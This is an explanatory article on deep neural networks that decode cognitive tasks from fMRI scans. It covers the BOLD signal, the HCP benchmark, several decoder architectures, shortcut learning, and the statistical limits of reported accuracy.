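# What the accuracy of deep learning decoders of cognitive state from fMRI does and does not show

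## How a deep network decodes a cognitive state from a brain scan

Brain decoding means predicting what a person is doing, perceiving or thinking from a recording of their brain activity. Much of this work uses functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygenation that follow neural activity. Researchers ask people in a scanner to perform a task and assume that the task puts them in a certain cognitive state, meaning a mental operation or content such as holding a picture in memory. They label each scan with the name of the task and train a model, the decoder, to predict the label from the brain activity. Decoding accuracy is the share of new scans whose label the decoder predicts correctly.

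Since the late 2010s, many decoders have been deep neural networks, which pass their input through a stack of simple layers. Training adjusts the network's internal weights, often millions of them, until its output matches the labels. These networks can take in the whole brain at once, so nobody has to choose the relevant regions beforehand, and the best identify the task correctly more than 95% of the time on standard data. Researchers disagree about what such a score shows. The network may have learned how brain activity relates to a cognitive state, or only that something else in the scan correlates with the label. Choosing between these interpretations requires knowing what the scanner records, where the labels come from and what the network computes.

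### What the scanner records

Active neurons draw extra blood to their surroundings. The blood brings more oxygen than the tissue uses, so the local concentration of deoxygenated haemoglobin falls. Deoxygenated haemoglobin has slightly different magnetic properties from oxygenated haemoglobin, so the scanner registers the fall as a small rise in the blood-oxygen-level-dependent (BOLD) signal.

The BOLD signal is thus a response of blood vessels to the energy needs of neurons. According to a 2026 review, *Theoretical, Technical, and Analytical Foundations*, the signal correlates better with local field potentials, which reflect the input neurons receive and process locally, than with the spikes they send over long distances. A fall in the signal is harder to interpret. Much evidence links a fall to inhibition, but *Characterising the Diffusion Functional Signature of Negative BOLD With Interleaved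 TMS‐fMRI* (2026) cites reports of a fall during very large increases in neural activity, such as seizures. Epp, Castrillón and colleagues (2025), in *BOLD signal changes can oppose oxygen metabolism across the human cortex*, found places where the signal and oxygen consumption moved in opposite directions. It is unsettled how common these places are, because estimates of oxygen consumption at a single point in the brain are noisy.

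A scan is a series of three-dimensional images, or volumes, made up of small cubes called voxels. Most of the decoders discussed here use data from the Human Connectome Project (HCP), a public dataset of about a thousand young adults. Its scanner took a complete volume every 0.72 seconds, with voxels 2 millimetres on a side. This resolution is high for fMRI, but a voxel can still represent a million or so brain cells, according to Scientific American's *What's a Voxel and What Can It Tell Us?* Blood vessels blur the image further, because part of the signal comes from in and around large ones, as a 2012 course text from the Society for Neuroscience explains. Neighbouring voxels therefore contain much the same information.

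The signal also lags, peaking about 5 to 10 seconds after the neural activity begins. *Analyzing Neuroimaging Data Through Recurrent Deep Learning Models* (Thomas, Heekeren and colleagues, 2019) reports this delay in its decoder's performance, with accuracy highest in the middle and later parts of each stretch of a task. A single volume mixes the after-effects of the previous several seconds. The changes are also small, only 1–2% of the underlying image (Lane, Tripathy and colleagues, 2026, *Scaling Vision Transformers for Functional MRI with Flat Maps*).

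fMRI data are awkward for machine learning because each volume has many voxels but most studies have few people. A standard HCP volume has about 900,000 voxels, of which some 132,000 lie in the grey matter of the cortex. The project's fourteen task runs yield 3,880 volumes per person, but volumes from one person resemble one another, and a typical fMRI study has only tens or hundreds of people. A model trained on such data can easily overfit, which means that it fits peculiarities of the training data that do not recur in anyone else.

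### Seven tasks and their labels

The Human Connectome Project chose seven tasks to engage a wide range of brain systems. Each task alternates between conditions in blocks, most of them between 10 and 30 seconds long, during which the person does the same kind of thing over and over. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2019), in *Decoding and mapping task states of the human brain via deep learning*, turned these tasks into a seven-way classification problem that later work adopted as a benchmark. They took one condition from each task:

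| Task | What the person does in the selected condition | Other conditions | Block length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion | Matches angry or fearful faces | Matching shapes | 18 s |
| Gambling | Guesses whether a hidden number is above or below 5, and mostly loses | The same, mostly winning | 28 s |
| Language | Listens to a short story | Arithmetic by ear | 20 s |
| Motor | Taps the fingers of the right hand | Left fingers, toes of either foot, tongue | 12 s |
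| Relational | Judges whether two pairs of objects differ in the same respect | Matching objects on a named feature | 16 s |
| Social | Watches shapes that seem to interact | Shapes moving at random | 23 s |
| Working memory | Reports whether a picture matches the one shown two before | Comparison with a fixed target; other kinds of picture | 27.5 s |

For working memory, the paper's table of conditions lists pictures of places, but its text lists pictures of body parts. Later studies on the benchmark used pictures of places.

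Researchers label these scans using the timing of the task, not the brain activity itself. The program that presents the stimuli logs when each block starts, and the project distributes the log as text files with columns for onset, duration and amplitude. Researchers cut the recording at those times and give each piece the name of its block. A piece labeled "gambling, loss" therefore comes from a block in which six of the eight trials were losses, however the person experienced them. The seven classes differ not only in the mental operation that the task's name suggests, but also in what people see, hear and do with their hands.

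### One scan through a convolutional network

In one block, for example, a person taps the fingers of the right hand for 12 seconds. Wang and colleagues also included the next 8 seconds to catch the delayed response. At 0.72 seconds per volume, these 20 seconds contain 27 complete volumes.

The HCP's standard preprocessing has already corrected the data for head movement and image distortions, aligned the functional scan with a detailed anatomical scan of the same person, and warped the result to fit a template brain. A given voxel position therefore refers to roughly the same place in everybody's head. Wang and colleagues cropped away most of the empty space around the brain, leaving 75 × 93 × 81 voxels, so the network receives an array of 27 × 75 × 93 × 81 values, or about 15 million numbers. Other groups also rescale each voxel's time series to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of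 one. This removes constant differences in brightness between tissues, which would otherwise be much larger than the BOLD changes.

The first layer deals with time. At every voxel *v* it forms three weighted sums of the 27 successive values and sets negative results to zero. Leaving out a normalisation step, the output of filter *c* is

$$h_c(v) = g\Big(b_c + \sum_{t=1}^{27} w_{c,t}\,x_t(v)\Big), \qquad g(z)=\max(0,z),$$

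where $x_t(v)$ is the signal in volume *t*, and training sets the weights $w$ and the offset $b$. A filter with negative weights on the early volumes and positive weights on the late ones would give a large output wherever the signal climbs during the block. Each voxel now has three numbers in place of 27.

The next layers deal with space, by convolution. A convolutional filter is a small cube of weights that slides through the volume and computes a weighted sum at each position:

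$$h(i,j,k) = g\Big(b + \sum_{l,m,n} w_{l,m,n}\,a(i-l,\,j-m,\,k-n)\Big),$$

with $a$ the output of the layer before. The same few weights serve for every position, so the filter detects a local pattern wherever it occurs, and the network needs far fewer weights than it would if every voxel had its own connection to every unit. Wang and colleagues stacked one such layer and four residual blocks, which are pairs of convolutions whose input is added back to their output to make deep stacks easier to train. Several of the layers move their filters two voxels at a time and so halve the grid in each direction. Units deep in the network thereby combine information from large parts of the brain. The last layers condense everything into 64 numbers and then into seven scores $z_1,\dots,z_7$, one for each task.

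A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{7} e^{z_j}}.$$

The predicted label is the task with the highest probability. During training, a loss measures how far the prediction is from the label in the log. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which for a single scan is $-\ln p_y$, where *y* is the correct task. A network that gives all seven tasks the same probability has a loss of ln 7, or about 1.95. If it gives "motor" a probability of 0.9 for the finger-tapping scan, the loss is about 0.11. Training computes how the loss would change with each weight, shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this with the next batch of scans. Wang and colleagues trained a network with about four million weights on 34,938 labelled pieces of scan, which took 72 hours on one graphics card.

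Blocks of different tasks have different lengths, so Nguyen, Ng and colleagues (2020) warn in *Attend and Decode* that a model given whole blocks would learn to tell the tasks apart by counting frames. Wang and colleagues avoided this by training on a random stretch of 27 volumes from each piece and testing on the first 27. Nguyen and colleagues cut to 28 volumes, but they had dropped the extra 8 seconds, which left some blocks too short, and they filled these by repeating the series from the beginning. A 16-volume motor block then repeats from the seventeenth volume and a relational block from the twenty-third, so a network could in principle tell the tasks apart by where the repetition starts.

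### Recurrent, attention-based and pretrained decoders

The model of Thomas and colleagues, DeepLight, decodes one volume at a time. It cuts the volume into horizontal slices, and eight convolutional layers reduce each slice to 960 numbers. These go in sequence to a long short-term memory (LSTM), a recurrent network that carries a store of information *C* from one step to the next. At slice *s* the update is

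$$C_s = f_s\,C_{s-1} + i_s\,C'_s,$$

where $C'_s$ is new content computed from the current slice, and the gates $f_s$ and $i_s$, with values between 0 and 1, set how much of the old store to keep and how much of the new content to add. One LSTM runs from the bottom of the brain to the top and another from top to bottom, and a softmax layer combines their final outputs. The recurrence is over space, then, although LSTMs more commonly process sequences in time.

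Attention-based decoders relate all the volumes in a clip to one another at once instead of stepping through them in order. In BAnD, a model by Nguyen and colleagues, a three-dimensional convolutional network first turns each volume into 512 numbers. A transformer then compares the volumes and computes how much each should contribute to the representation of the others, so distant moments can affect each other directly. An extra artificial "volume" at the front gathers information from the whole clip, and the classifier uses only this extra volume.

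*Attention module improves both performance and interpretability* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) uses the word attention for something different. The filters in its network's first layer extend over time as well as the three dimensions of space. The modules after that layer compute a mask *A*, with values between 0 and 1, over locations in the brain. Each module multiplies its ordinary features *M* by 1 + *A*, which strengthens some locations relative to others.

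Unlike these networks, which learn from labelled scans from the start, a masked autoencoder first trains without labels. Lane and colleagues cut clips of fMRI into patches, hid 90% of them and trained a network, CortexMAE, to fill in the hidden patches from the rest. They then trained a small classifier on top of the finished network to predict labels. Researchers call such a network an fMRI foundation model because the same pretrained network can serve many prediction tasks, including some with few labelled scans.

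### Measuring accuracy

A network with millions of weights can do very well on the scans it was trained on, so researchers divide the data into three parts. They use the training data to set the weights, the validation data to make choices about the training, above all when to stop, and the test data only to measure the reported accuracy. Wang and colleagues used 70% of their 1,034 people for training, 10% for validation and 20% for testing, and rotated the parts five times. They kept all of each person's scans in the same part. Each person contributes several blocks of the same task, so a split by block would put near-copies of the training data in the test data.

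A decoder's accuracy means little unless it is compared with the score possible without any information from the brain. One such baseline is the chance level, the expected score of a uniformly random guess, which is one divided by the number of classes, or 14.3% for seven tasks. When the classes are unequal in size, always guessing the most common one scores higher. In the data of Nguyen and colleagues, working memory blocks made up 5.6% of the samples, while a program that always answered "language" would be right on the 22.2% that were story blocks. This score, called the majority-class rate, is the fairer baseline for uneven data.

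Overall accuracy can also hide large differences between tasks, so Wang and colleagues report an F1 score for each one. The score falls when the decoder misses blocks of that task or wrongly assigns other blocks to it. Language scored 97.6% and motor 97.3%, but relational processing scored only 89.8% and gambling 83.7%. The decoder most often confused gambling with relational processing. In both tasks, people look at simple displays on a screen and answer by pressing one of two buttons.

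### The record of scores

Decoding across people predates deep learning. Poldrack, Halchenko and Hanson (2009), in *Decoding the Large-Scale Structure of Brain Function*, trained several kinds of classifier on some people's brain scans and tested them on other people's. Accuracy reached 80%, where chance was 13%. The result showed that whole-brain activity is similar enough across people for a classifier to identify a new person's task most of the time.

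Ten years later Wang and colleagues reported 93.7% accuracy on the seven HCP tasks. In the same month Thomas and colleagues reported much lower accuracy on a finer distinction. Their model, DeepLight, classified from a single volume whether a person was looking at a body part, a face, a place or a tool. It was right for 68.3% of the volumes from 30 people outside the training data, against a chance level of 25%. Its accuracy rose to about 80% in the later part of a block.

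On the seven tasks, BAnD reached 95.1% accuracy, and 97.2% after Nguyen and colleagues froze its convolutional part and trained a new transformer on top with larger batches. An LSTM trained from scratch together with the convolutional network reached only 53.4%, but an LSTM placed on top of BAnD's already trained convolutional part reached 97.0%. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that attention captures the complex course of the signal over time. However, attention seems to have helped mainly in training the spatial part of the network, since the LSTM did about as well as the transformer once that part was trained.

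Jiang and colleagues raised the figure to 97.4%. Gains of this size between papers are hard to attribute to the architecture, because the test conditions also changed. Jiang and colleagues combined the decoder's votes over all segments of a block, whereas Wang and colleagues had used only the first 27 volumes. When Nguyen and colleagues rebuilt an earlier convolutional network from Wang's group and trained it on clips without the extra 8 seconds, it scored 91.4%. Comparisons within a single paper are more reliable. In Jiang and colleagues' own tests, the attention modules raised their network's score from 96.1% to 97.4%.

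By 2026 the seven-way problem left little room for improvement, and Lane and colleagues tested CortexMAE on finer distinctions. One test was to identify which of 24 kinds of object, such as a zebra or a pizza, a person had just seen. A new picture appeared every 4 seconds, so the slow brain responses to several pictures overlapped in each clip. Accuracy was 31.0% for a person and pictures that were both absent from the classifier's training data, compared with 7% for always naming the most common kind. The other test was to distinguish 21 conditions from the HCP tasks in 16-second clips, where always naming the most common condition would give 17%. CortexMAE named the condition correctly in 98.9% of clips from 110 people whose data were absent from both the pretraining and the classifier's training.

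## The inference from accuracy to a claim about the brain

CortexMAE's accuracy of 98.9% describes only its predictions. Researchers usually hope to conclude that the network has also learned a meaningful mapping between brain activity and cognitive states. That conclusion could be any of three claims. The predictive claim is that the network predicts the label correctly in new data. The neural claim is that it does so from neural activity that changes with the cognitive state. The representational claim is that this activity is how the brain represents the state. According to Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen (2019), calling information a representation implies that downstream neurons use it in a way that contributes to behaviour.

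If a decoder correctly labels new people's scans "working memory" often enough, the predictive claim is true. The neural claim is false if the decoder identifies the task from how people move their heads, or from a response to the pictures that would be the same if people looked at them without remembering anything. The representational claim is true only if the brain also uses the decoded activity when the person compares one picture with another.

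Accuracy alone establishes very little about the brain. If the scan $X$ and the label $Y$ were statistically independent, no rule could be right more often than $\max_y P(Y=y)$, the majority-class rate. A decoder whose true accuracy is higher therefore proves that scan and label are related, but not how.

### Prediction and interpretation

Some uses of a decoder need only the predictive claim. *Deconstructing multivariate decoding for the study of brain function* (Hebart and Baker, 2017) distinguishes decoding for prediction from decoding for interpretation. Its examples of prediction include brain-computer interfaces for paralysed patients and forecasts of how a disease will progress. For these uses, the source of the information does not matter, provided it is present wherever people use the decoder. If patients with some disease always moved more in the scanner, a diagnostic program could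 use the movement.

In decoding for interpretation, which aims to explain how the brain works, the same movement would be a confound, however consistently it accompanied the disease. Accuracy need not be high for this purpose. A decoder that distinguished pictures of cars from pictures of chairs with only 55% accuracy, but reliably above chance, would still show that the data contain information about the difference. Hebart and Baker also warn against treating accuracy as a standard measure of effect size. Averaging several responses to the same condition before decoding can raise accuracy without any change in the brain. The rise from 93.7% to 97.4% on the seven HCP tasks is therefore progress in prediction, but it is weak evidence of how strongly the brain distinguishes the tasks.

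The 2006 Pittsburgh Brain Activity Interpretation Competition showed how far accurate prediction can diverge from understanding the brain. Entrants had to predict from fMRI scans how people had rated segments of films for features such as objects, sounds and emotions. Hebart and Baker recount that the winners were data scientists who acknowledged that they knew little about the brain. Many of the voxels their classifier used lay in the ventricles, which are fluid-filled cavities without neurons, and in other regions associated with physiological noise. The most predictive voxels may have reflected head motion rather than the brain's response to the films. The following year the organisers added a separate prize for contributions to neuroscience.

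### Six premises

An argument from a high score to the representational claim needs six premises, each of which could be false while accuracy stays high:

1. The score is reliably above chance. With a small test set, or after a choice among many models by their test scores, a high score can be luck.
2. The information comes from neural activity. People may move their heads differently in each task, and the network may recognise the movement.
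3. The cognitive state is what differed between the labels. Working memory blocks show pictures and language blocks play a story, so a network could separate them by the response of the visual cortex.
4. The relation holds beyond the people and setting sampled. A network that learns from young adults in one scanner may rely on something peculiar to that group or that machine.
5. Researchers can identify the features the network used. Accuracy is an omnibus test, as *How machine learning is shaping cognitive neuroimaging* puts it, which assesses the model as a whole and not the contribution of each variable.
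6. The brain itself uses that information. A decoder may read out a pattern that no other part of the brain responds to, which is one reason to doubt what *Decoding the Brain* calls the "decoder's dictum", the inference from decodable to represented information.

A practical classifier needs only a reliable score and a relation between fMRI data and labels that holds wherever people will use it. The neural claim also requires that the score come from neural activity and that the labels differ in the cognitive state. Researchers could defend this claim without knowing which voxels the network used, for instance by showing that head motion cannot account for the score. But they have to identify the features to say which brain regions are involved. The representational claim also requires that the brain use the information. Weiskopf (2021), in *What Decoding Can't Do*, objects to inferring a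 region's function from successful decoding, partly because classifiers are sensitive to activity that may not be part of the process under study.

### Shortcuts

A network can do well on held-out data for the wrong reason. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that perform well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions. In the paper's toy example, a network learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars in the training data were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When Geirhos and colleagues removed the link between location and shape, it did no better than random guessing, because it had learned to classify the objects by their location.

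An ordinary test set cannot expose such a rule. The accuracy of a rule $f$ on data from a distribution $P$ is

$$A_P(f) = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[f(x)=y\big].$$

Let $f$ classify by shape and $g$ by location. If shape and location always go together in $P$, then $f(x)=g(x)$ for every picture, so $A_P(f)=A_P(g)$ however large the test set is. Distinguishing the two rules requires data from a different distribution, in which shape and location do not always go together. Holding out some of the people in the HCP tests the decoder on new brains, but with the same scanning set-up and task program.

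Ordinary training does not favour the intended rule either. Cross-entropy depends only on the predicted probabilities and the labels. Geirhos and colleagues note that it encourages networks to stop learning once they have found a simple predictor. More data of the same kind rarely helps, because it contains the same misleading association.

A radiology study shows how large the effect can be. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a convolutional network on chest X-rays from two American hospital systems, Mount Sinai and the National Institutes of Health. They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the network scores a randomly chosen image with pneumonia higher than one without. Guessing yields 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1. The AUC was 0.931 on new patients from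 the two training systems, but 0.815 on patients from a third system, in Indiana.

Zech and colleagues propose that the network had learned to recognise the hospital. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and only 1.2% of the NIH images, so ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. A network trained to identify the hospital was right for more than 99.9% of the images from these two hospitals. One clue was a metal token that technicians place on the patient to mark left and right, but most parts of the image were enough on their own to identify the hospital.

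Zech and colleagues then varied the strength of the shortcut. They assembled five datasets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with an overall pneumonia rate of 5% in each dataset. Only the split of cases between the hospitals changed:

| Rate at Mount Sinai | Rate at NIH | AUC at the training hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
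| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

Networks that did better at the hospitals they had trained on did worse in Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 images there showed pneumonia, but the gap between the two scores was statistically significant in all four unbalanced datasets and absent in the balanced one.

The original network's AUC was still 0.805 within Mount Sinai alone, where knowing the hospital is no help, so it had learned something that correlates with pneumonia. Geirhos and colleagues therefore go too far when they describe it as predicting reasonably well "without learning much about pneumonia at all". Some of what it learned may have been another shortcut, because inpatients at Mount Sinai had pneumonia more often than emergency patients and a network could tell the two departments' images apart without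 error.

The problem is not limited to this case. Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021), in *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that networks for detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays were accurate on images from sources they had trained on but performed poorly on images from other sources. *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining* (2026) reports that the scanning site can be predicted from the output of brain-MRI foundation models, and that measured attributes of the people scanned do not explain this. A decoder could therefore use information about the site, but this does not prove that any particular decoder does.

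A decoder of the HCP tasks cannot use the hospital shortcut, because the same people perform all seven tasks in the same scanner. Any shortcut it uses must vary with the task, as movement or the pictures on the screen might. Testing at a new site may not expose such a shortcut. Zech and colleagues discuss an example from medicine, in which a network meant to detect a collapsed lung may instead detect the chest tube used to treat it. Such a network could do well at every hospital that uses chest tubes and still miss patients who have not yet been treated. Likewise, a decoder that recognises working memory by the pictures would pass a test in any laboratory that ran the same task.

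Decoders that reconstruct pictures from fMRI have a related weakness. *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity* (2024) attributes much of their apparent success to test pictures that resemble the training pictures, and to image generators that fill in plausible content. *Concept Generalization in Visual Brain Decoding via Encoder-Generated fMRI* (2026) found that three current decoders largely failed on kinds of objects missing from a person's own training data, and that standard metrics can give a high score to a reconstruction that lacks the object.

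### Linear decoders and flexible networks

Researchers worried about what decoders pick up before deep networks became common. A linear decoder multiplies each voxel's signal by a weight and adds up the results, and even this simple rule can exploit noise as well as signal. Suppose that voxel 2 contains a signal $s$ that differs between two conditions, plus a random fluctuation $n$, and that voxel 1 contains only $-n$. Adding the two voxels cancels the noise:

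$$x_1 + x_2 = -n + (s + n) = s.$$

The best decoder gives both voxels the same weight, although voxel 1 on its own carries no information about the condition.

In another of Hebart and Baker's examples, there is no signal. A voxel has the same average in both conditions but fluctuates more in one. A linear decoder can set a threshold slightly to one side of the average, so that nearly all of the steady condition falls on one side and part of the variable condition on the other. If both conditions are equally common and follow bell curves, one ten times as wide as the other, the best single threshold is right about 70% of the time. A nonlinear decoder can reach an accuracy of about 90% by using two thresholds and assigning values far from the average, in either direction, to the variable condition. In fMRI, differences in variability may come from neurons, but head motion, heartbeat and breathing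 also affect them.

Deep networks make this worry more serious because they can use any voxel and any combination of voxels. A linear decoder can only use weighted sums, and researchers who apply one to a single chosen region at least know where the information was. Most of the voxels that Wang and colleagues fed to their network lay outside the grey matter of the cortex, in areas such as deeper brain structures, white matter and the ventricles. Lane and colleagues avoid part of the problem by giving CortexMAE flattened maps of the cortex, but head movement disturbs the signal there too.

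### The promise and three challenges of deep learning

The same flexibility is the main argument for using deep networks. *Challenges for cognitive decoding using deep learning methods* (Thomas, Ré and Poldrack, 2021), whose first author also led the work on DeepLight, points out that researchers often do not know in advance how a cognitive state relates to brain activity. The relation can differ between people and within one person over time, and it may not be linear. A deep network can learn from data a relation that a linear decoder might miss, and can disregard variation that is irrelevant to the label.

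Thomas, Ré and Poldrack see interpretability as one of three obstacles, because a network's accuracy does not show which features of the scan support its decisions. They recommend methods that score each voxel's contribution, and advise checking how much accuracy falls when the highest-scoring features are removed. *Interpreting mental state decoding with deep learning models*, a later version of the review, adds that a network can often decode a state from a fraction of the voxels related to it, because nearby voxels have similar signals. Even a perfect account of what the network used would then leave out much of the relevant brain activity.

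Another obstacle is the small size of most fMRI datasets. The proposed remedy is to pretrain on large public collections, but these are hard to combine because laboratories use labels inconsistently. For example, researchers apply the label "working memory" both to a task in which people read sentences aloud and then repeat the last word of each, and to one in which they hear a mixed series of letters and digits and report them in sorted order. Only the sorting task requires people to rearrange what they remember. Pretraining without labels, as in CortexMAE, avoids this problem. However, when Lane and colleagues compared current fMRI foundation models, they found that the models decoded states fairly robustly but that none predicted personal traits reliably.

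The remaining obstacle is that a network's accuracy may not be reproducible or robust. Its score depends partly on chance details of training, such as its random initial weights, and a laboratory with enough computing power can raise the score by tuning these details to a particular test set. Networks may also fail when the data change slightly, or rely on shortcuts like those in the X-ray case. Thomas, Ré and Poldrack therefore recommend training the network repeatedly with different random splits of the data and testing it on scans from other laboratories.

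None of these remedies would show that the brain uses what the network decodes. In 2021 the three researchers described the field's aim as characterising a region's representations by finding which cognitive states can be identified from its activity, which assumes that the region represents those states. The later version describes the aim more modestly, as finding the mental states that researchers can reliably identify from the activity.

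## How small samples make accuracy unreliable

A decoder's test score is an estimate of how often the decoder would be right across the population of interest, based only on the people who were scanned. Most studies scan few people, even when they collect many scans from each.

### People and trials

Suppose researchers test a decoder on 20 people with 50 trials each, and it labels 800 of the 1,000 trials correctly. If every trial were an independent test, like the toss of a biased coin, the standard error of the accuracy $p$ over $n$ trials would be

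$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.8\times 0.2}{1000}} \approx 0.013.$$

The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so the result would be 80% give or take 2.5 points.

Trials from the same person are not independent, however. One person lies still and follows the instructions, while another dozes off or has a brain that fits the template badly. The decoder may then be right on nearly all of one person's trials and wrong on many of the other's. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between being right on one trial and being right on another trial of the same person. With $m$ trials per person, the variance of the measured accuracy grows by a factor called the design effect:

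$$D = 1+(m-1)\rho.$$

If $\rho$ is 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.2 = 10.8, and the 1,000 trials give about as much information as 93 independent ones. The standard error rises to 4.2 points and the interval to about ±8 points. The value of 0.2, which is assumed for this example, means that the decoder's true accuracy varies between people with a standard deviation of about 18 points, so it might be 95% for one person and 60% for another.

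Longer scanning sessions hardly help, because as the number of trials per person grows, the effective number of trials approaches a limit equal to the number of people divided by $\rho$ (100 in the example). Doubling the trials per person raises the effective number from 93 to 96, whereas doubling the number of people raises it to 185 and narrows the interval to ±6 points.

Researchers can avoid the mistake by computing one accuracy per person and treating those 20 figures as the data. Or they can bootstrap, by drawing 20 people at random from the sample thousands of times, with repeats allowed in each draw, and recomputing the accuracy each time. The spread of the results gives a confidence interval. According to *Classical Statistics and Statistical Learning in Imaging Neuroscience*, neuroimaging researchers seldom reported such intervals.

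The best HCP results are fairly safe from sampling error. CortexMAE's score of 98.9% is based on 110 people, and even if each person counted as a single trial, its true accuracy would almost certainly be above 90%. Sampling error matters more for small studies and for claims that one network beats another by a percentage point or two.

### Error bars from cross-validation

When a study has few participants, a fixed test set wastes data, so researchers often use cross-validation. They divide the participants into, say, five groups, or "folds", train the decoder on four, test it on the fifth, and repeat until every group has been the test group once. The reported accuracy is the average of the five scores.

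Varoquaux (2017), in *Cross-validation failure*, measured how far such averages are from the truth. On real brain-imaging data, Varoquaux compared the cross-validated accuracy with the accuracy on a large portion of the data kept aside. About one estimate in ten was wrong by 10 points or more. Simulations gave similar errors for a linear classifier with a true accuracy of 75%, which Varoquaux could check against 10,000 fresh cases. For problems with two classes, the paper gives these rules of thumb for the range that contains 90% of the estimates:

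| Number of cases | Error of the estimated accuracy |
|---|---|
| 30 | ±15 points |
| 100 | ±10 points |
| 300 | ±6 points |
| 1,000 | ±3 points |

The coin-tossing formula gives ±7 points for 100 cases. This understates the error because it leaves out variation from training and any correlation between cases. Many studies also have fewer than 100 cases. The median was 89 among 642 studies that Varoquaux gathered from reviews and a literature search, where a case was either a trial or a person, depending on the study.

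The spread of scores between folds underestimates the error in measured accuracy. With five folds, any two training sets share three quarters of their data, so the five scores are not independent. In Varoquaux's simulations, intervals calculated from this spread were at best about 0.7 times as wide as they should have been.

Later work is more encouraging about repeating the procedure. Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau (2026), in *Crossing the Validation Crisis*, split the same data at random many times, retrained after every split, and averaged the scores. They expressed the benefit as a gain $G$, the factor by which a single test set would have to grow to give an equally precise estimate. For $K$ splits,

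$$G \approx \frac{K}{1+(K-1)\,\omega}.$$

The formula has the same form as the design effect, with repeated splits in place of repeated trials. The redundancy $\omega$ is the share of test cases that two splits have in common, multiplied by the correlation between the two models' errors on those cases. If each split tests 20% of the data and all the models make the same mistakes, $\omega$ is 0.2 and the gain cannot exceed 5. The gain came close to that limit for ridge regression, a stable linear method, after 200 splits of simulated data. It reached 10 for a small neural network, whose mistakes changed more from one training set to the next. On real tissue images and written reviews, the gain reached about 11 after 20 splits.

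Eve and colleagues assume that the cases are independent, and they did not test brain scans. In a decoding study, each split would have to keep a person's scans together, and more splits would not add people to the sample. Gorriz (2026), in *When Is Accuracy Evidence?*, shows with simulated data that splitting can add uncertainty when a small sample contains rare subgroups, because a training set may include few or no members of those subgroups.

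Gorriz's proposal is to report an upper limit on the error rate in place of the bare accuracy. In the simplest version, for $n$ independent test cases, the true error rate $R$ and the measured rate $\hat R$ satisfy

$$R \le \hat R + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

with a probability of at least $1-\delta$. With 100 cases and $\delta$ = 0.05, the added term is 0.12. A measured accuracy of 80% then supports the claim that the true accuracy is at least 68%. This limit is deliberately cautious, and it still assumes independent cases, so 100 trials from five people would not qualify.

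### Testing a score against chance

A small test set also makes it easy to beat chance by luck. Someone who guesses between two labels on 30 trials will be right on more than 63% of them about one time in twenty. The standard check is a permutation test. Researchers shuffle the labels, which breaks any link between label and scan, then train and test the decoder again. They repeat this many times to find out what scores arise by luck alone. If $b$ of $B$ shuffled datasets score at least as high as the real one, the p-value is

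$$\frac{1+b}{1+B}.$$

When each person contributes several trials, the shuffling should be done within each person, so that the shuffled data keep the differences between people.

Varoquaux's searches of the literature suggested that only about 15% of fMRI decoding studies used permutation tests. Computing time is an obstacle for deep networks. One training run took Wang and colleagues 72 hours, so repeating it 999 times with shuffled labels would take about eight years on the same graphics card. A faster version keeps the trained network and shuffles only the labels of the test scans, which tests whether that particular network's predictions are related to the labels.

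An accuracy estimate can pass the test and still be imprecise. The decoder in the example above would easily beat a chance level of 50%, but its true accuracy could be 72% or 88%.

### Networks that memorise their training data

A deep network can reach high training accuracy even when the labels are meaningless. Thomas, Ré and Poldrack (2023) demonstrated this with three datasets in *Benchmarking explanation methods for mental state decoding with deep learning models*. In one, 58 people either felt painful heat or looked at a photograph of a former partner. The other two contained the HCP motor and working memory tasks, with 44 people each. For working memory, the network classified the kind of picture. The networks had only three or four convolutional layers and received one map of estimated brain activity per trial.

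As a check on methods for explaining a network's decisions, Thomas and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training data and trained for 1,000 passes through the data, where ordinary training took at most 100:

| Dataset | Chance | Training accuracy, shuffled labels | Validation accuracy, shuffled labels | Mean test accuracy, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat or rejection | 50% | 94.9% | 55.3% | 89.3% |
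| Motor | 20% | 76.0% | 22.5% | 96.2% |
| Working memory | 25% | 84.0% | 17.5% | 77.8% |

The networks had memorised which scan had which label. This is possible because a brain map has far more voxels than a study has maps. If no map is a weighted sum of the others, even a linear decoder can find voxel weights that reproduce any assignment of labels.

The experiment proves that a good fit to the training data is no evidence that a network has learned anything about the brain. Accuracy on held-out data can still be such evidence, because validation accuracy was correctly near chance when the labels were shuffled and there was nothing to learn. The experiment also does not prove that networks trained on the true labels memorise them. Ordinary training stopped once the validation loss no longer improved, and the resulting networks did well on scans from new people. Anyone who suspects that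 a high test score reflects memorisation therefore has to show that information about the test data leaked into the training.

### Random seeds and data splits

The test accuracies for the true labels are averages over ten networks per dataset. The ten networks had the same architecture and were tested on the same people. They differed only in the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the training data, and in how Thomas and colleagues divided the remaining scans between training and validation. Their accuracy ranged from 71.9% to 82.0% on the working memory data, from 86.9% to 91.5% on the heat or rejection data, and from 94.4% to 98.8% on the motor data. A laboratory that trained a single network on the working memory data could have reported an accuracy anywhere from about 72% to 82%, so a rival architecture that scored 80% might have looked much better or slightly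 worse.

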